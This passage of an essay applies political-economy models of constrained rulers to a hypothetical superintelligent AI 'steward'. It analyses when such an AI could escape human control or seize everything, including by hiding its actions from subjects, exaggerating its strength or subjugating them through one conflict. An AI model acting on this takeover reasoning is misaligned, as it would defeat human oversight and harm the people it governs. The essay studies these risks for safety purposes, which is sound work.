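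Fearon considers whether citizens could learn of one another's grievances through individual protests. If everyone could see a lone protester, and a lone protest always set off a general revolt, citizens could get as much as they would if everyone saw everything. He finds this implausible in a large population. It would be easier for a few organized groups, such as trade unions or branches of government, because each could make its grievance known to the others.

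Organized groups have difficulties too. Ertürk (2019) points out in *Elite Collective Agency and the State* that elites who want to deter the state from abusing its power also rely on it to discipline defectors in their own ranks.

### Elections as a public alarm

Regular elections solve the problem in Fearon's model because everyone knows when the next one is due. If the ruler cancels it, all the citizens find out at once, and they can all protest. If he holds it, citizens who received the agreed share vote for him, and those who received less vote against him. Everyone then learns from the published count how many citizens received less, whereas before each had known only about his own share. A ruler who loses and refuses to leave faces the same general protest as one who cancels the vote.

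In the simplest version, the ruler has to step down if even one citizen votes against him, so he loses office if he robs anyone. Majority rule works equally well on average. The ruler could choose five of the nine citizens at random each year and give them 18 each, enough to win their votes, and over time each citizen would average 10. Either way, the citizens get as much as they could if they saw everything the ruler did. The threat of revolt still keeps the ruler to the rules, and people know from the election when to carry it out.

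Elections can also prevent needless revolts. Suppose a single citizen, or a group that acts as one, can remove the ruler without help but sees only their own income. In one year out of ten, bad luck reduces that income to zero, however well the ruler behaves. If the citizen forgave bad years, the ruler could steal everything and blame bad luck. So the citizen has to remove the ruler after every bad year, even one who did nothing wrong.

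An honest ruler then expects a shorter time in office and has to keep more each year to make honesty worthwhile. With the earlier numbers, he can pass on only 81, which the citizen receives nine years out of ten, for an average of 72.9. If a revolt costs 20 and happens once every ten years, the average falls to 70.9. With elections, the citizen can tell the ruler to leave, and he goes peacefully because he would lose his office either way, so the average stays at 72.9.

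All this depends on people agreeing about whether an election was honest. Fearon notes that elected rulers often become dictators through steps too small to be a clear signal for revolt. They may ban an opposition candidate, buy a broadcaster or add a few votes in some districts. Citizens who receive different information about the count face the same problem as citizens without elections, because each has private suspicions but doesn't know how many others share them.

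Independent observers can help if their verdict is clear. In Ukraine in the winter of 2004–05, reports of fraud from domestic and foreign monitors prompted mass protests that removed the incumbents. But when many monitoring groups disagree, their reports may only add to the confusion.

### The leader's own supporters

A ruler may also answer to a much smaller group, the people who put him in power. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) models a leader who needs captains to help him conquer an island. He can pay them only from the island's revenue, after they have won, so he faces the same commitment problem as a king who wants a loan.

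In a numerical example by the economist Roger Myerson, the island yields 90 a year, a new challenger arrives every five years on average, and each battle costs a captain 5. When leaders can make credible promises and compete for support, each ends up with 30 captains. A captain then has an even chance of being on the winning side and needs 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile. The ruler therefore pays the 30 captains a total of 75 a year and keeps 15.

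Whether the captains can trust the ruler to pay depends on what they can do together. Suppose they meet regularly at his court. If he cheats one of them, they all hear about it and refuse to fight for him when the next challenger arrives. Until then, he can keep all the revenue, which is worth 90 / (0.05 + 0.2) = 360 to him after discounting at 5 percent a year. Keeping his promises is worth only 100, even though it gives him an even chance of surviving each challenge. He would cheat, and captains who can work this out won't fight for him in the first place.

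If the leader is challenged and falls as soon as the captains lose confidence in him, cheating is worth nothing to him and paying is worth 100, so he pays. Myerson calls this a strong court. A leader who gives his supporters the means to remove him can therefore recruit an army he otherwise could not. In this example, an absolute leader, who deals with each captain separately so that none learns how he treats the others, cannot raise any force if his rivals have more than about 12 captains.

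Myerson uses "personal constitution" for the standards that a leader's supporters expect him to meet. A written constitution can gain force from these standards. If a leader has always proclaimed his obedience to the written rules, his supporters may take a breach as a sign that he would cheat them too. But this may not protect people whom the supporters regard as alien, because the leader can mistreat those people without losing his supporters' trust.

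In Myerson's account, the ruler's ordinary authority also depends on coordination. Suppose two peasants arrive at the same ripe field. Whoever claims it alone gains 5, but if both claim it, they fight and each loses 3. If the recognized ruler awards the field to one of them, the other does best to walk away, even without soldiers to enforce the award, because he expects the first to claim it. The ruler's revenue comes from charging for such decisions. But he has this power only because people recognize him as the ruler, and they can come to recognize somebody else.

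Myerson notes that some rulers, such as Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, kept power while terrorizing their own courts. He explains that a tyrant can spread so much suspicion that nobody dares to organize against him. He regards such cases as exceptions in which early supporters misjudged their leader. He argues that tyrannies should do badly in competition with other regimes, because every regime eventually faces an outside challenge and then needs people who will fight for it willingly.

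This argument depends on the challengers. If none ever came, the captains' threat to stay home from the next battle would be empty, and they would have to overthrow the ruler themselves.

### When everyone together is too weak

In all three models, the ruler loses if enough of the right people act together. Weingast assumes that a joint challenge always works. Fearon assumes that *k*, the number of protesters needed, is no larger than the number of citizens. In Myerson's model, a leader with no captains has no chance of winning a battle. These assumptions are reasonable for human rulers, who cannot fight a whole nation alone and need officials and soldiers who may refuse to help.

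Fearon's model might not fit a superintelligent steward. Suppose the nine citizens and the 100 a year stay the same, but removing the ruler takes twelve protesters. He then stays in office even if all nine citizens protest every year. Sharing any of the 100 would leave him with less that year and gain him nothing later, so he keeps it all. His office is now worth 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000 to him instead of 100. The citizens can foresee this, so none of them will give up 2 to protest.

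When five protesters were enough, the game had good equilibria and bad ones, and the citizens' problem was reaching a good one. With twelve needed, the only equilibrium left is the one in which the ruler takes everything. A collective reputation for protesting doesn't help, because the ruler has no reason to fear the protest. Elections don't help either. A ruler who held one, counted the votes honestly and lost by nine to nothing would still stay, because he gets 100 a year in office and nothing if he resigns.

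The table gives the most that each citizen can get on average, leaving aside equilibria in which protests actually occur:

| What citizens know | 5 protesters needed | 12 protesters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees every share | 10 | 0 |
| Each sees only his own share, small protests go unnoticed, and there are no elections | 0 | 0 |
| Each sees only his own share, with regular and honest elections | 10 | 0 |

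When five protesters are needed and the citizens get nothing, they have failed to coordinate. They have enough power between them but cannot agree on when to use it. Better institutions, such as a clearer constitution, an honest vote count or a free press, could raise each citizen's share from 0 to 10 without making anyone stronger. When twelve are needed, the citizens lack capacity, and these institutions would still leave them with nothing because they would be too weak even if they all protested.

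An observer might find it hard to tell which problem a country has, because in both cases the ruler takes everything and nobody protests. The difference would show only if everyone acted at once, and people who suspected they were too weak would be reluctant to try.

Some institutions give subjects power over a ruler as well as spreading information. When Parliament made the army's funding lapse every year, it gained a way to hurt the king without having to win a battle. In Fearon's terms, such a rule lowers the number of people needed to stop a ruler. But the ruler has to respect that rule too, which was Levinson's objection to Madison's remedy. A rule that gives people power has to be in force before the ruler can overturn it, and must leave them with something he cannot easily take back.

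In Fearon's model, subjects lose their power over a ruler more abruptly than they would in practice. With nine citizens, a ruler may have to share 90 if nine protesters can remove him, but he shares nothing if it takes ten. A real revolt has some chance of success, and even a failed one can use up a ruler's money, soldiers or time, so a ruler who expects to win may still prefer to avoid the fight. The model also assumes that the ruler cares only about what he keeps. A ruler who wanted his subjects to prosper would share with them no matter how many protesters it took to remove him.

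A steward could escape control even if it were not stronger than all of humanity combined. If its subjects could still stop it by acting together, it would only need to hide from them what it had done to others, or treat enough of them well that they had no wish to help the rest. In that case, public records that the steward could not alter and an independent vote count would matter a great deal. If its subjects could not stop it even by acting together, it would publish honest records, hold elections on time and resign after losing one only if it chose to.

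## How unequal the parties can be before the limits fail

Outside Fearon's model, a revolt usually has some chance of success and costs the ruler something even if it fails. In political economists' main models, how much restraint such a threat can support depends on each side's odds in conflict, meaning its chance of winning if the rules break down and the two sides fight. The most that the weaker side can secure shrinks steadily as its odds get worse, until the limits protect almost nothing.

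### Why losers obey an election

A party that loses an election has to hand the government to its rivals, even if it commands the army at the time. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski asked why any party would do this. He argued that even losers with no love of democracy obey when obeying is worth more to them than fighting, which it can be if they have a good chance of winning later elections.

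Suppose control of the government is worth 100 a year, and two parties compete for it every year with equal chances. A party that has just lost gets nothing this year but expects 50 a year from next year onward. At a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 0.9 × 50 / (1 − 0.9) = 450 today. If the party fights instead, it has an even chance of taking power permanently, but the war reduces the value of control by a fifth, to 80 a year. Permanent control is then worth 800, and an even chance of it is worth 400, which is less than 450, so the loser accepts the result.

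Fearon puts Przeworski's idea into a formula. Let *p* be a party's chance of winning an election, *q* its chance of winning by force, and α the fraction of the pie that fighting destroys. The party prefers elections if *p* is at least (1 − α)*q*. Its rival makes the same comparison with its own chances, 1 − *p* and 1 − *q*. Both sides prefer elections only if

(1 − α)*q* ≤ *p* ≤ (1 − α)*q* + α.

In the example, *q* is 0.5 and α is 0.2, so *p* must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A party that could win only 30 percent of elections would expect 30 a year from voting and 40 from fighting, so it would fight. If it could win 70 percent, its rival would fight.

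The formula compares waiting with fighting before anyone has voted. A party that has just lost has more reason to fight, because it gets nothing this year. With a 42 percent chance of winning each future election, it would expect 378 from waiting and 400 from fighting. Accounting for the losing party's choice narrows the range to between about 0.44 and 0.56.

The range in Fearon's formula is always as wide as α, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. The odds in conflict determine where the range lies. Suppose a steward would win a war against humanity with probability 0.999, and the war would destroy 1 percent of the pie. The steward's chance of winning an election must be between about 0.989 and 0.999, which leaves the people a chance of about 0.1 to 1.1 percent. With an election every four years, they would win one about every 360 to 4,000 years. If they won more often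 than about once every 360 years, the steward would do better by fighting.

These comparisons depend on what each party believes about its future chances, and one party's conduct can change the other's beliefs. According to a 2023 article on the political science site Good Authority, a party that tries to overturn an election may convince its rivals that they will never be allowed to win again. The rivals then have less reason to obey the rules, and both sides may eventually stop obeying them.

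### Whether a coin would do as well

Fearon objects that Przeworski's account doesn't explain why anyone would hold elections. If elections are meant to share power in proportion to force, the parties could flip a coin or take turns instead. A coin would work better than an election, because the parties could weight it to match their odds in a conflict exactly, whereas their odds in an election depend on the voters.

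If the parties can divide the pie, they don't need a coin either. Parties that dislike risk would both prefer that one govern and give the other a fixed share, under threat of a fight if the payments stopped. Under the steward, people would then receive between about 0.1 and 1.1 percent of the pie every year, instead of all of it once in several centuries. This would be much better for people living at times when they would otherwise have received nothing. It might make them rich, since 1 percent of an economy a thousand times larger than today's would be ten times what people have now. But they could not threaten war to get a larger share.

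Przeworski (1999), in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, replies that no contract could cover every question a ruler must decide. Whoever decides the remaining questions can use that power to weaken the other side, and the agreed shares would then no longer match the odds. The parties therefore write down what they can and take turns deciding the rest. Fearon remains unconvinced, and calls elections "bizarrely elaborate and ineffectual" if they are only a way of randomizing. Przeworski's reply is still a useful warning about a steward, which would decide the unwritten questions almost all the time. Its subjects might not have thought of some of those questions when they agreed to the contract.

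Przeworski also thinks that a vote, unlike a coin toss, shows roughly who would win a fight when people are about equally strong and equally armed. The eighteenth-century French philosopher Condorcet thought that societies had adopted majority rule for this reason, to place authority where the force was. Przeworski concedes that votes stop measuring force once war depends on professionals and advanced technology, though they still show who would rebel and over what. If a steward did not depend on human soldiers, a landslide against it would show how many people were angry but would barely change its estimate of who would win.

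### Grossman's constitution

How much a party minds losing an election also depends on what the winner may do in office. In *Constitution or Conflict?*, Grossman (2002) studied constitutions that limit the winner's powers as well as deciding who wins. In his model, parties A and B repeatedly face the same dispute, such as how to divide national income or how far to tolerate a religion. The outcome is a number X between 0 and 1. A wants X to be 1 and B wants it to be 0, so X is A's share of the disputed matter and 1 − X is B's.

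| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α, β | A's stake and B's stake: how much each cares about getting its way |
| P_A, P_B | Each party's chance of winning a constitutional contest, such as an election |
| X_A | The most that A may take for itself when it wins |
| X_B | The least that B must leave to A when B wins |
| Q_A, Q_B | Each party's odds in conflict |
| C_A, C_B | What a conflict would cost each party |
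| ρ | The discount factor |

In Grossman's notation, α is A's stake, no longer the fraction a war destroys. The size of a stake matters only relative to the cost of a conflict, so the important quantities are the ratios C_A/α and C_B/β.

The constitution is self-enforcing if neither party would break it, whether it wins or loses a contest. The loser can break it by rejecting the result and starting a conflict at once. The winner can break it by ignoring the limit on its powers and taking everything for one round, after which the other party stops trusting it and the two fight over the dispute in every later round.

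Grossman finds that the parties can design a self-enforcing constitution only if neither cares too much about the dispute compared with the losses a conflict would cause, and neither has too big an advantage in conflict. Caring about the future makes this easier. He also finds that winning a contest must not matter too much. The limits must leave the loser enough to make waiting worthwhile and the winner enough that it doesn't prefer to break them.

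Grossman's April 2002 revision of the paper corrects an oversight and qualifies the second finding. Some constitutions can hold without limits on the winner, but limits can sustain a constitution that would otherwise fail. A loser who rebels bears the losses from conflict immediately, while a winner who cheats bears them only from the next round. Limiting the winner therefore does more to keep the loser loyal than to tempt the winner to cheat.

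Przeworski, Rivero and Xi (2015) similarly conclude, in *Elections as a conflict processing mechanism*, that whether parties can settle conflicts by elections depends on the balance of military force, how sharply society is divided, and whether institutions moderate what the winners do.

### The most that the weaker side can get

Suppose A is the stronger party. Grossman's condition (6) applies while A governs, and condition (7) applies while B governs. He wrote both in terms of A's share, but rearranging them shows how much A would let B have.

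If A ignores the limit while it governs, it gets everything this round but has to fight in every later round. In each fight, A has a chance Q_A of winning everything and loses C_A whatever the outcome, so a fight is worth Q_A − C_A/α on average, as a fraction of A's stake. At a discount factor of 0.9, the present round makes up a tenth of the total value of all rounds, and later rounds make up the rest. If Q_A is 0.6 and C_A/α is 0.2, breaking the limit gives A an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.46. A will obey only a constitution that gives it at least 46 percent, which leaves at most 54 percent for B.

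The same steps work for any values. While A governs, B's discounted share, meaning its average share over all rounds with later rounds counting for less, can be at most

ρ(Q_B + C_A/α).

The cap is a little higher while B governs, at Q_B + C_A/α, because A would have to start fighting without first taking everything for a round. The table uses a discount factor of 0.9 and compares two parties of similar strength with a steward and its subjects. The steward's numbers are illustrative.

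| | Similar strength | Steward and people |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker side's odds in conflict, Q_B | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| Stronger side's cost of conflict relative to its stake, C_A/α | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| Most the weaker side can get while the stronger side governs | 54% | 0.54% |
| Most the weaker side can get while it governs itself | 60% | 0.6% |

The formula adds the weaker side's odds of winning to the stronger side's losses from war, so a party with no hope of winning can still protect itself by making a war damaging to the stronger side. If the people had no chance against the steward, but the steward would lose 20 percent of its stake each time it fought them, the cap would be 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 percent.

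As the people's odds and the steward's costs both approach zero, the cap does too. The only self-enforcing constitution left is one that gives the steward everything, no matter who wins the contests. Elections might continue, but the winners couldn't change anything the steward cared about.

With the steward's numbers, even that constitution is self-enforcing under Grossman's revised formula only if a conflict would cost the people at least about 10.5 percent of their stake. If it would cost them less, they would gain more after winning an election by seizing everything for one round, which is worth a tenth of the total, than by keeping to rules that give them at most 0.6 percent. In practice, people who took office beside a steward probably could not seize everything even for one round.

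Grossman assumes that the parties fight again in every round and bear the losses of war each time. He notes that the winner of a single war might instead subjugate the loser for good and bear those losses only once, which seems closer to what a steward could do. Under that assumption, the cap while A governs becomes ρ(Q_B + (1 − ρ)C_A/α), which is 37.8 percent for the parties of similar strength but only about 0.14 percent for the steward's subjects.

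A more patient steward would leave them even less. At a discount factor of 0.99, the cap falls to about 0.10 percent. In the earlier loan example, patience gave the king a reason to repay. But when a ruler can gain permanent control through a one-time loss, patience makes taking control more attractive, because the more the ruler values the future, the less that loss matters.

### When the stronger side cares little

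A nearly unbeatable ruler may still leave its subjects a great deal on matters that are not worth a fight to it. Suppose a conflict would cost the steward 1 each round, the people's odds are 0.001, and the discount factor is 0.9. The cap then depends on the steward's stake:

| Steward's stake, α | Most the people can get while the steward governs |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.54% |
| 20 | 4.6% |
| 2 | 45% |
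| 1 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 100% |

A steward might fight to stop people from building a rival system but not bother to control how they run their schools. Whether it would have little at stake in most of what people care about depends on its motives, which Grossman's model takes as given.

The cap is the most that people could get under a self-enforcing constitution, and they might get much less. B's minimum is Q_B − C_B/β, because B will rebel if obeying would give it less than that. If a conflict would cost B 20 percent of its stake and B's odds are 0.4, B can insist on at least 20 percent. People with odds of 0.001 can insist on nothing if a war would cost them even a thousandth of their stake. Grossman leaves open which constitution the parties would choose between the minimum and the cap.

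The cap also depends on Grossman's assumption that B will fight in every later round if A breaks the limits, which seems doubtful when the parties are very unequal. The assumption is plausible for the party with odds of 0.4, which gains an average of 20 percent of its stake from each fight and would get nothing by surrendering. But if a war would cost the people 11 percent of their stake and their odds were 0.001, they would lose about that much each time they fought, so they would do better to surrender.

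A steward that expected its subjects to surrender could break every limit without fighting. It would have no reason to leave them even 0.54 percent, and a small stake would not help them, because the steward would have no conflict to avoid. The calculated caps are therefore generous to the weaker side. People sometimes fight hopeless wars out of anger or pride, and a steward that expected this would have more reason to hold back. But its restraint would then depend on its subjects acting against their own interests.

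### Two constitutions that failed

Grossman tested his conclusions against the secession of eleven Southern US states in 1861 and the Nazi seizure of power in Germany in 1933. For seventy years, Northern and Southern politicians had settled their disputes over slavery by compromise. By 1860 the South no longer held half the seats in the Senate, and that year Abraham Lincoln won the presidency without carrying any Southern state. His party wanted to keep slavery out of the western territories. In the model's terms, the North had become more likely to win and intended to take more if it did.

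According to Grossman, this explains why the existing constitution failed, but not why the two sides couldn't agree on another one. There were many proposals. John C. Calhoun, a Southern politician, had suggested two presidents, one from each region, each able to veto laws. The Crittenden Compromise of December 1860 would have given slavery explicit constitutional protection where it already existed, but both sides rejected it. Slaveholders also distrusted offers of compensation for freeing the people they held, because they believed Britain had broken its assurances to planters in the West Indies once those planters lost their political power.

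Grossman concludes that the stakes before the American Civil War had become too large for any constitution to work. Living conditions for many Northern workers had worsened since the late 1840s. They wanted free land in the West, and the expansion of slavery threatened to keep them from getting it. Slaveholders had enjoyed about fifteen years of rapid growth and expected more. Both sides may also have underestimated the cost of the war, which killed about 600,000 men. The case therefore supports Grossman's claims about stakes and costs more than his claims about unequal strength.

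The German case also involves unequal strength. The Nazis tried four times between March 1932 and March 1933 to win power through elections. Their best result in 1932 was 37 percent of the vote in July, which made them the largest party but left them far short of a majority. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. Police and Nazi storm troopers arrested opponents during the next campaign, but the Nazis and their allies won only a slim majority in March, which was not enough to establish a dictatorship by constitutional means.

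Eighteen days later, the Nazis pushed the Enabling Act through parliament, with many opposition deputies in police detention and storm troopers lining the aisles. The act gave Hitler dictatorial powers, and within months he had banned every other party. In Grossman's view, no constitution could have satisfied the Nazis, because they wanted total power very badly, had a good chance of taking it by force, and expected to lose little in doing so.

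Both cases fit the model, but they are a weak test of it because Grossman estimates the parties' odds, stakes and costs from what historians wrote after the event. The Nazis' quick victory suggests that their odds were good, but a constitution's designers would have had to know those odds beforehand. The model also leaves out the enslaved people, whose freedom was in question.

### Dominant parties and dominant dictators

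The survival of democracies provides broader evidence. Przeworski reports that democracies are more likely to fall when one party holds more than two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, and that they are most stable when the head of government changes every two to five years. He concludes that democracy is more likely to survive when no single force dominates completely and permanently.

Income mattered far more in Przeworski's data. A democracy with an income per person below $1,000 (in 1985 dollars) had an expected life of about eight years, and no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976, at $6,055. Seats in a legislature are also a poor measure of force, since a party can have many voters and no soldiers. The finding is consistent with the theory but does not test it directly.

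Evidence from Colombia seems to contradict the idea that an even balance of power keeps the peace. In *When is Democracy an Equilibrium?*, Chacon, Robinson and Torvik (2006) studied the years 1946 to 1950 of La Violencia, a conflict between the country's Liberal and Conservative parties. They found that the fighting was worse in municipalities where support for the two parties was more evenly balanced. They explain that a larger group is more likely to win an election but also more likely to win a fight. If both groups have a good chance of winning a fight, both may be tempted to start one. On this view, democracy may be stable only when one group is dominant.

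This is a serious objection to the idea that equal strength brings peace, but a weaker one to Grossman's cap, which concerns how much the weaker side can get. A small minority may keep the peace because it would lose a fight, and the majority because it wins the elections anyway. The municipality is then peaceful, but the minority has little power to stop the majority from mistreating it.

Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, finds a similar peace in a model where a ruler can pay an opposition not to fight. The payment has to be largest when the ruler's odds of winning are intermediate. A nearly invincible ruler can keep the peace with a small payment, because the opposition expects so little from fighting. Luo also lets the ruler's odds grow over time, up to a maximum set by factors such as geography and military technology. If that maximum is extremely high, no agreement can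 make the ruler stop short of it, because the ruler can expect to keep the peace with small payments after reaching it.

Dictatorships show what happens to agreements between a ruler and people who start out nearly as strong. Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, collected data on dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional process. Of the 303 for whom it was clear how they lost power, popular uprisings removed 32, while insiders such as ministers and officers removed 205, or about two-thirds, so most dictators evidently had good reason to fear their allies.

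Some dictators gain so much power that their allies can no longer credibly threaten to remove them. Svolik calls these dictators "established" and the rest "contested". Stalin began as the first among equals, but after the purges of the 1930s he had unlimited power over every Soviet official. Mao listened to other interests within the Chinese system before 1958 but later overrode them. Established dictators tend to stay in power for a long time and to lose it for reasons unrelated to their allies. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein, and a popular uprising removed Muammar Gaddafi.

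Svolik found that formal institutions, such as party committees with fixed rules, did little to restrain established dictators. In China, rules of collective leadership constrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who each led one of two evenly balanced coalitions, but not Mao or Deng Xiaoping, who had far more followers and prestige than anyone around them. Svolik argues that committees help a dictator's allies notice when he takes more than his share, but that the allies must still be able to punish him.

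Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, describe the same change in a formal model. A ruler controls some fraction of the power in a country and needs a certain fraction to stay in office. If he controls 40 percent and needs 60, he has to recruit allies who control the other 20 and share the benefits of office with them. If he controls 70 percent, he can rule alone. Boix and Svolik analyze only rulers who need allies, since they regard these as the normal case. They also predicted that rulers would abandon institutions when power shifted in their favor. They tested this with indirect measures of such shifts, including the end of the Cold War and a country's dependence on a few exports, and found that the existence of legislatures changed as predicted.

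In a review of research on power sharing in dictatorships, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) conclude that a ruler who gives rivals offices or money shares power only if the deal also ensures that breaking it would hurt him. Where institutions are weak, this is still possible if the rivals have the means to use force.

The evidence on dictators supports the models better than the evidence on democracies, because it concerns people who could remove a ruler by force. But even established dictators were less secure than a steward might be. Saddam Hussein faced a stronger foreign army, Gaddafi faced a population that could fight, and Stalin grew old. A steward that governed the whole world would have no foreign enemies and would not age.

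### What the calculations leave out

In Grossman's model, both parties know the odds, the costs and each other's stakes. A steward might know all of these far better than its subjects do. It could then exaggerate its strength to make them surrender, or hide a weakness they could have used to demand more. The parties in 1861 misjudged only the cost of a war between human armies, and both had some experience of such wars. People would know much less about a war against a system more capable than themselves.

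Przeworski and Grossman also hold the odds fixed in their calculations. Grossman suggests letting the odds depend on who won earlier contests and conflicts. That dependence would matter a great deal for a bargain people made with an AI system before it became stronger than they were.

Grossman's parties also want opposite things. Whatever A gains in the dispute, B loses, and A has no reason to leave B anything except to avoid a conflict. This describes some disputes well, but a steward and its subjects might agree about many matters. The model doesn't estimate how many, and the cap applies only where they disagree.

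Finally, the parties have nothing to offer each other except peace. They divide a fixed amount that neither needs the other's work, money or cooperation to produce. William III, however, needed Parliament's taxes. In Grossman's formula, the loss of those taxes would be part of C_A, the cost to the stronger side of breaking with the weaker one. A people with almost no chance of winning a war could therefore still have a large share if their ruler could not do without them.

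## What rulers have needed from the ruled, and what a superintelligence would not

William III shared power because he could not fight his war without Parliament's money. Rulers have also needed workers, officials, soldiers and information, and they have had to fear crowds too large for their guards to handle. Premise 4 is the forecast that a superintelligent steward could defeat, or do without, every party with power of its own. It holds only if the steward would have nothing to fear from crowds and none of these needs, since its subjects could withhold anything it still needed.

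Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a state may serve its people more because it needs them than because they vote. They think people overlook this because no state has ever managed without human work and cooperation.

### Money and work

Most governments get their money by taxing what their people earn and spend. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labor for over a century. A government that wants more revenue therefore has a reason to build schools and roads, and people who pay for a government can demand a say in it. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, attribute responsive government to rulers' need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

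The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain the spread of democracy partly by industrialization. For about five thousand years nearly all states were dictatorships, and democracy became common only in the last two hundred, as countries industrialized. In farming societies the rich owned land, which voters could easily divide among themselves. Factory owners had less to fear from voters, because a factory is hard to divide and its owner can build the next one elsewhere. They also gained more from schools, which trained their workers, and lost more from strikes and unrest. If machines did all the work, the rich would no longer gain from other people's education or lose from their strikes. Theories of why democracy spread are hard to confirm, but if this one is right, full automation would remove much of what made democracy acceptable to the powerful.

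Oil-rich countries are the closest thing to a test, because oil lets a government raise money without taxing anyone's work. Political scientists call a state that lives on such income a rentier state. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that a country may have both oil and a long history of autocracy without one causing the other. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make those countries more authoritarian.

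Rulers with similar oil incomes have also treated their people very differently. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and had kept the same autocrats since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats with oil money build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's ruler did.

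Older institutions can also protect people. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil. Its national oil fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian.

The oil evidence therefore doesn't settle whether a ruler who stops needing taxes becomes less accountable. It is also a limited guide to a steward, because every oil state has still depended on its people in some way. Oman's sultan did not need his subjects' taxes, but he had reason to fear their revolt, and all oil states need people to guard their palaces and run their wells.

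Drago and Laine expect labor-replacing AI to weaken rulers' incentives to look after their people more than oil does. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to prepare their people for other work, and it cannot replace soldiers or civil servants. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 the average government in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5 percent of its revenue from corporate taxes. Oil supplies about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies supplied similar shares, governments would have much less to lose from neglecting everyone else.

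Under Grossman's formula, even people with almost no chance of winning a conflict can secure up to about 18 percent of whatever is in dispute if the ruler would lose 20 percent of its stake in each round because its subjects stopped working and paying taxes. If machines could replace 95 percent of the lost work and taxes, the ruler would lose only 1 percent of its stake per round, and the people's maximum would fall to about 1 percent, even though their odds of winning a war had not changed.

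### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

Even a rich ruler needs people to carry out orders. In *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (2013), Dragu and Polborn model a ruler who wants to break the law and administrators, such as police officers and soldiers, who decide how much effort to put into helping. Administrators who carry out an illegal order may be punished once the ruler loses power. Greece began prosecuting soldiers and police officers within two years of its return to democracy in 1974. Courts in Chile and Argentina began convicting hundreds of officials more than twenty years after military rule ended.

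Officials who fear punishment if the ruler loses power are slow to carry out illegal orders, so the ruler may do better with a legal policy that they carry out well than with an illegal one that they carry out badly. Each official has less to fear when the others work harder at repression, because their effort makes the ruler more likely to stay in power.

In Dragu and Polborn's numerical example, the ruler gains 1 for each unit of effort his officials make and loses 1 for each unit by which the policy differs from the one he wants. Officials put an effort of 2 into legal orders. Illegal orders have two stable outcomes. If officials expect each other to work hard, each puts in 1.876 and faces about a 3 percent chance of punishment. If they expect each other to hold back, each puts in 0.592 and the chance is about 84 percent.

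Suppose that obeying the law would cost the ruler 1, leaving him with 2 − 1 = 1. If he breaks the law, he gets 1.876 when officials work hard and 0.592 when they are reluctant, so he breaks it only in the first case. He will accept a limit that costs him at most 0.124 in the first case and 1.408 in the second. Most of the restraint in this example comes from what officials expect of each other, and Dragu and Polborn suggest that well-known human rights laws can shape those expectations by making refusal the obvious response.

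The Arab uprisings of 2011 show how much a ruler depends on soldiers. The rulers of Tunisia and Egypt fell when soldiers did not use force against the crowds, while the rulers of Bahrain and Syria, whose soldiers were willing to use it, held on. These cases don't show that fear of later punishment decided what the soldiers did.

Dragu and Polborn's example has no machines, but it can easily include some. Suppose machines do part of the work and always put in an effort of 2, because they obey every order and fear no punishment. The human officials start from the outcome in which they hold back.

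| Share of work done by obedient machines | Effort of each human official | Average effort | Costliest limit the ruler will obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.41 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| 12% | 1.89 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| 100% | no human officials | 2 | 0 |

The officials' reluctance drops sharply as the machines' share rises from 10 to 12 percent. The machines make the ruler more likely to survive, so the humans are less afraid of being punished if he falls. They then work harder, which makes him safer still. The exact tipping point comes from made-up numbers and would differ elsewhere, but a ruler may be able to escape this check without replacing most of his soldiers.

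Machines that refused illegal orders would have the opposite effect. If they did 12 percent of the work, the outcome in which everyone works hard at repression would disappear. The human officials would settle at about 0.56, and the ruler would obey limits that lower his payoff by up to about 1.5.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document in which Anthropic sets out how it wants its AI model Claude to behave, notes that people who seized power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that advanced AI could make their cooperation unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such a power grab requires, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks.

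For a steward, the more important assumption in Dragu and Polborn's model is that no ruler keeps power forever. Officials fear punishment only because they expect the ruler to fall someday. If nobody expected a steward to fall, human officials would put the full effort of 2 into illegal orders as well as legal ones, and the steward would have no reason to obey any limit it disliked. Conscience would still lead some people to refuse to fire on a crowd, but their refusal would matter only as long as the steward needed them, and a steward that ran its own machines would not.

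### Knowledge

Rulers also depend on people who know things they don't. The sociologist Michael Mann observed that in earlier societies the state had trouble reaching anyone out of the ruler's sight. A king who wanted to tax a distant valley had to rely on someone who knew who lived there and what they owned, and that person could bargain with or mislead him. Even now, officials and judges use their own judgment about what a law means when they apply it.

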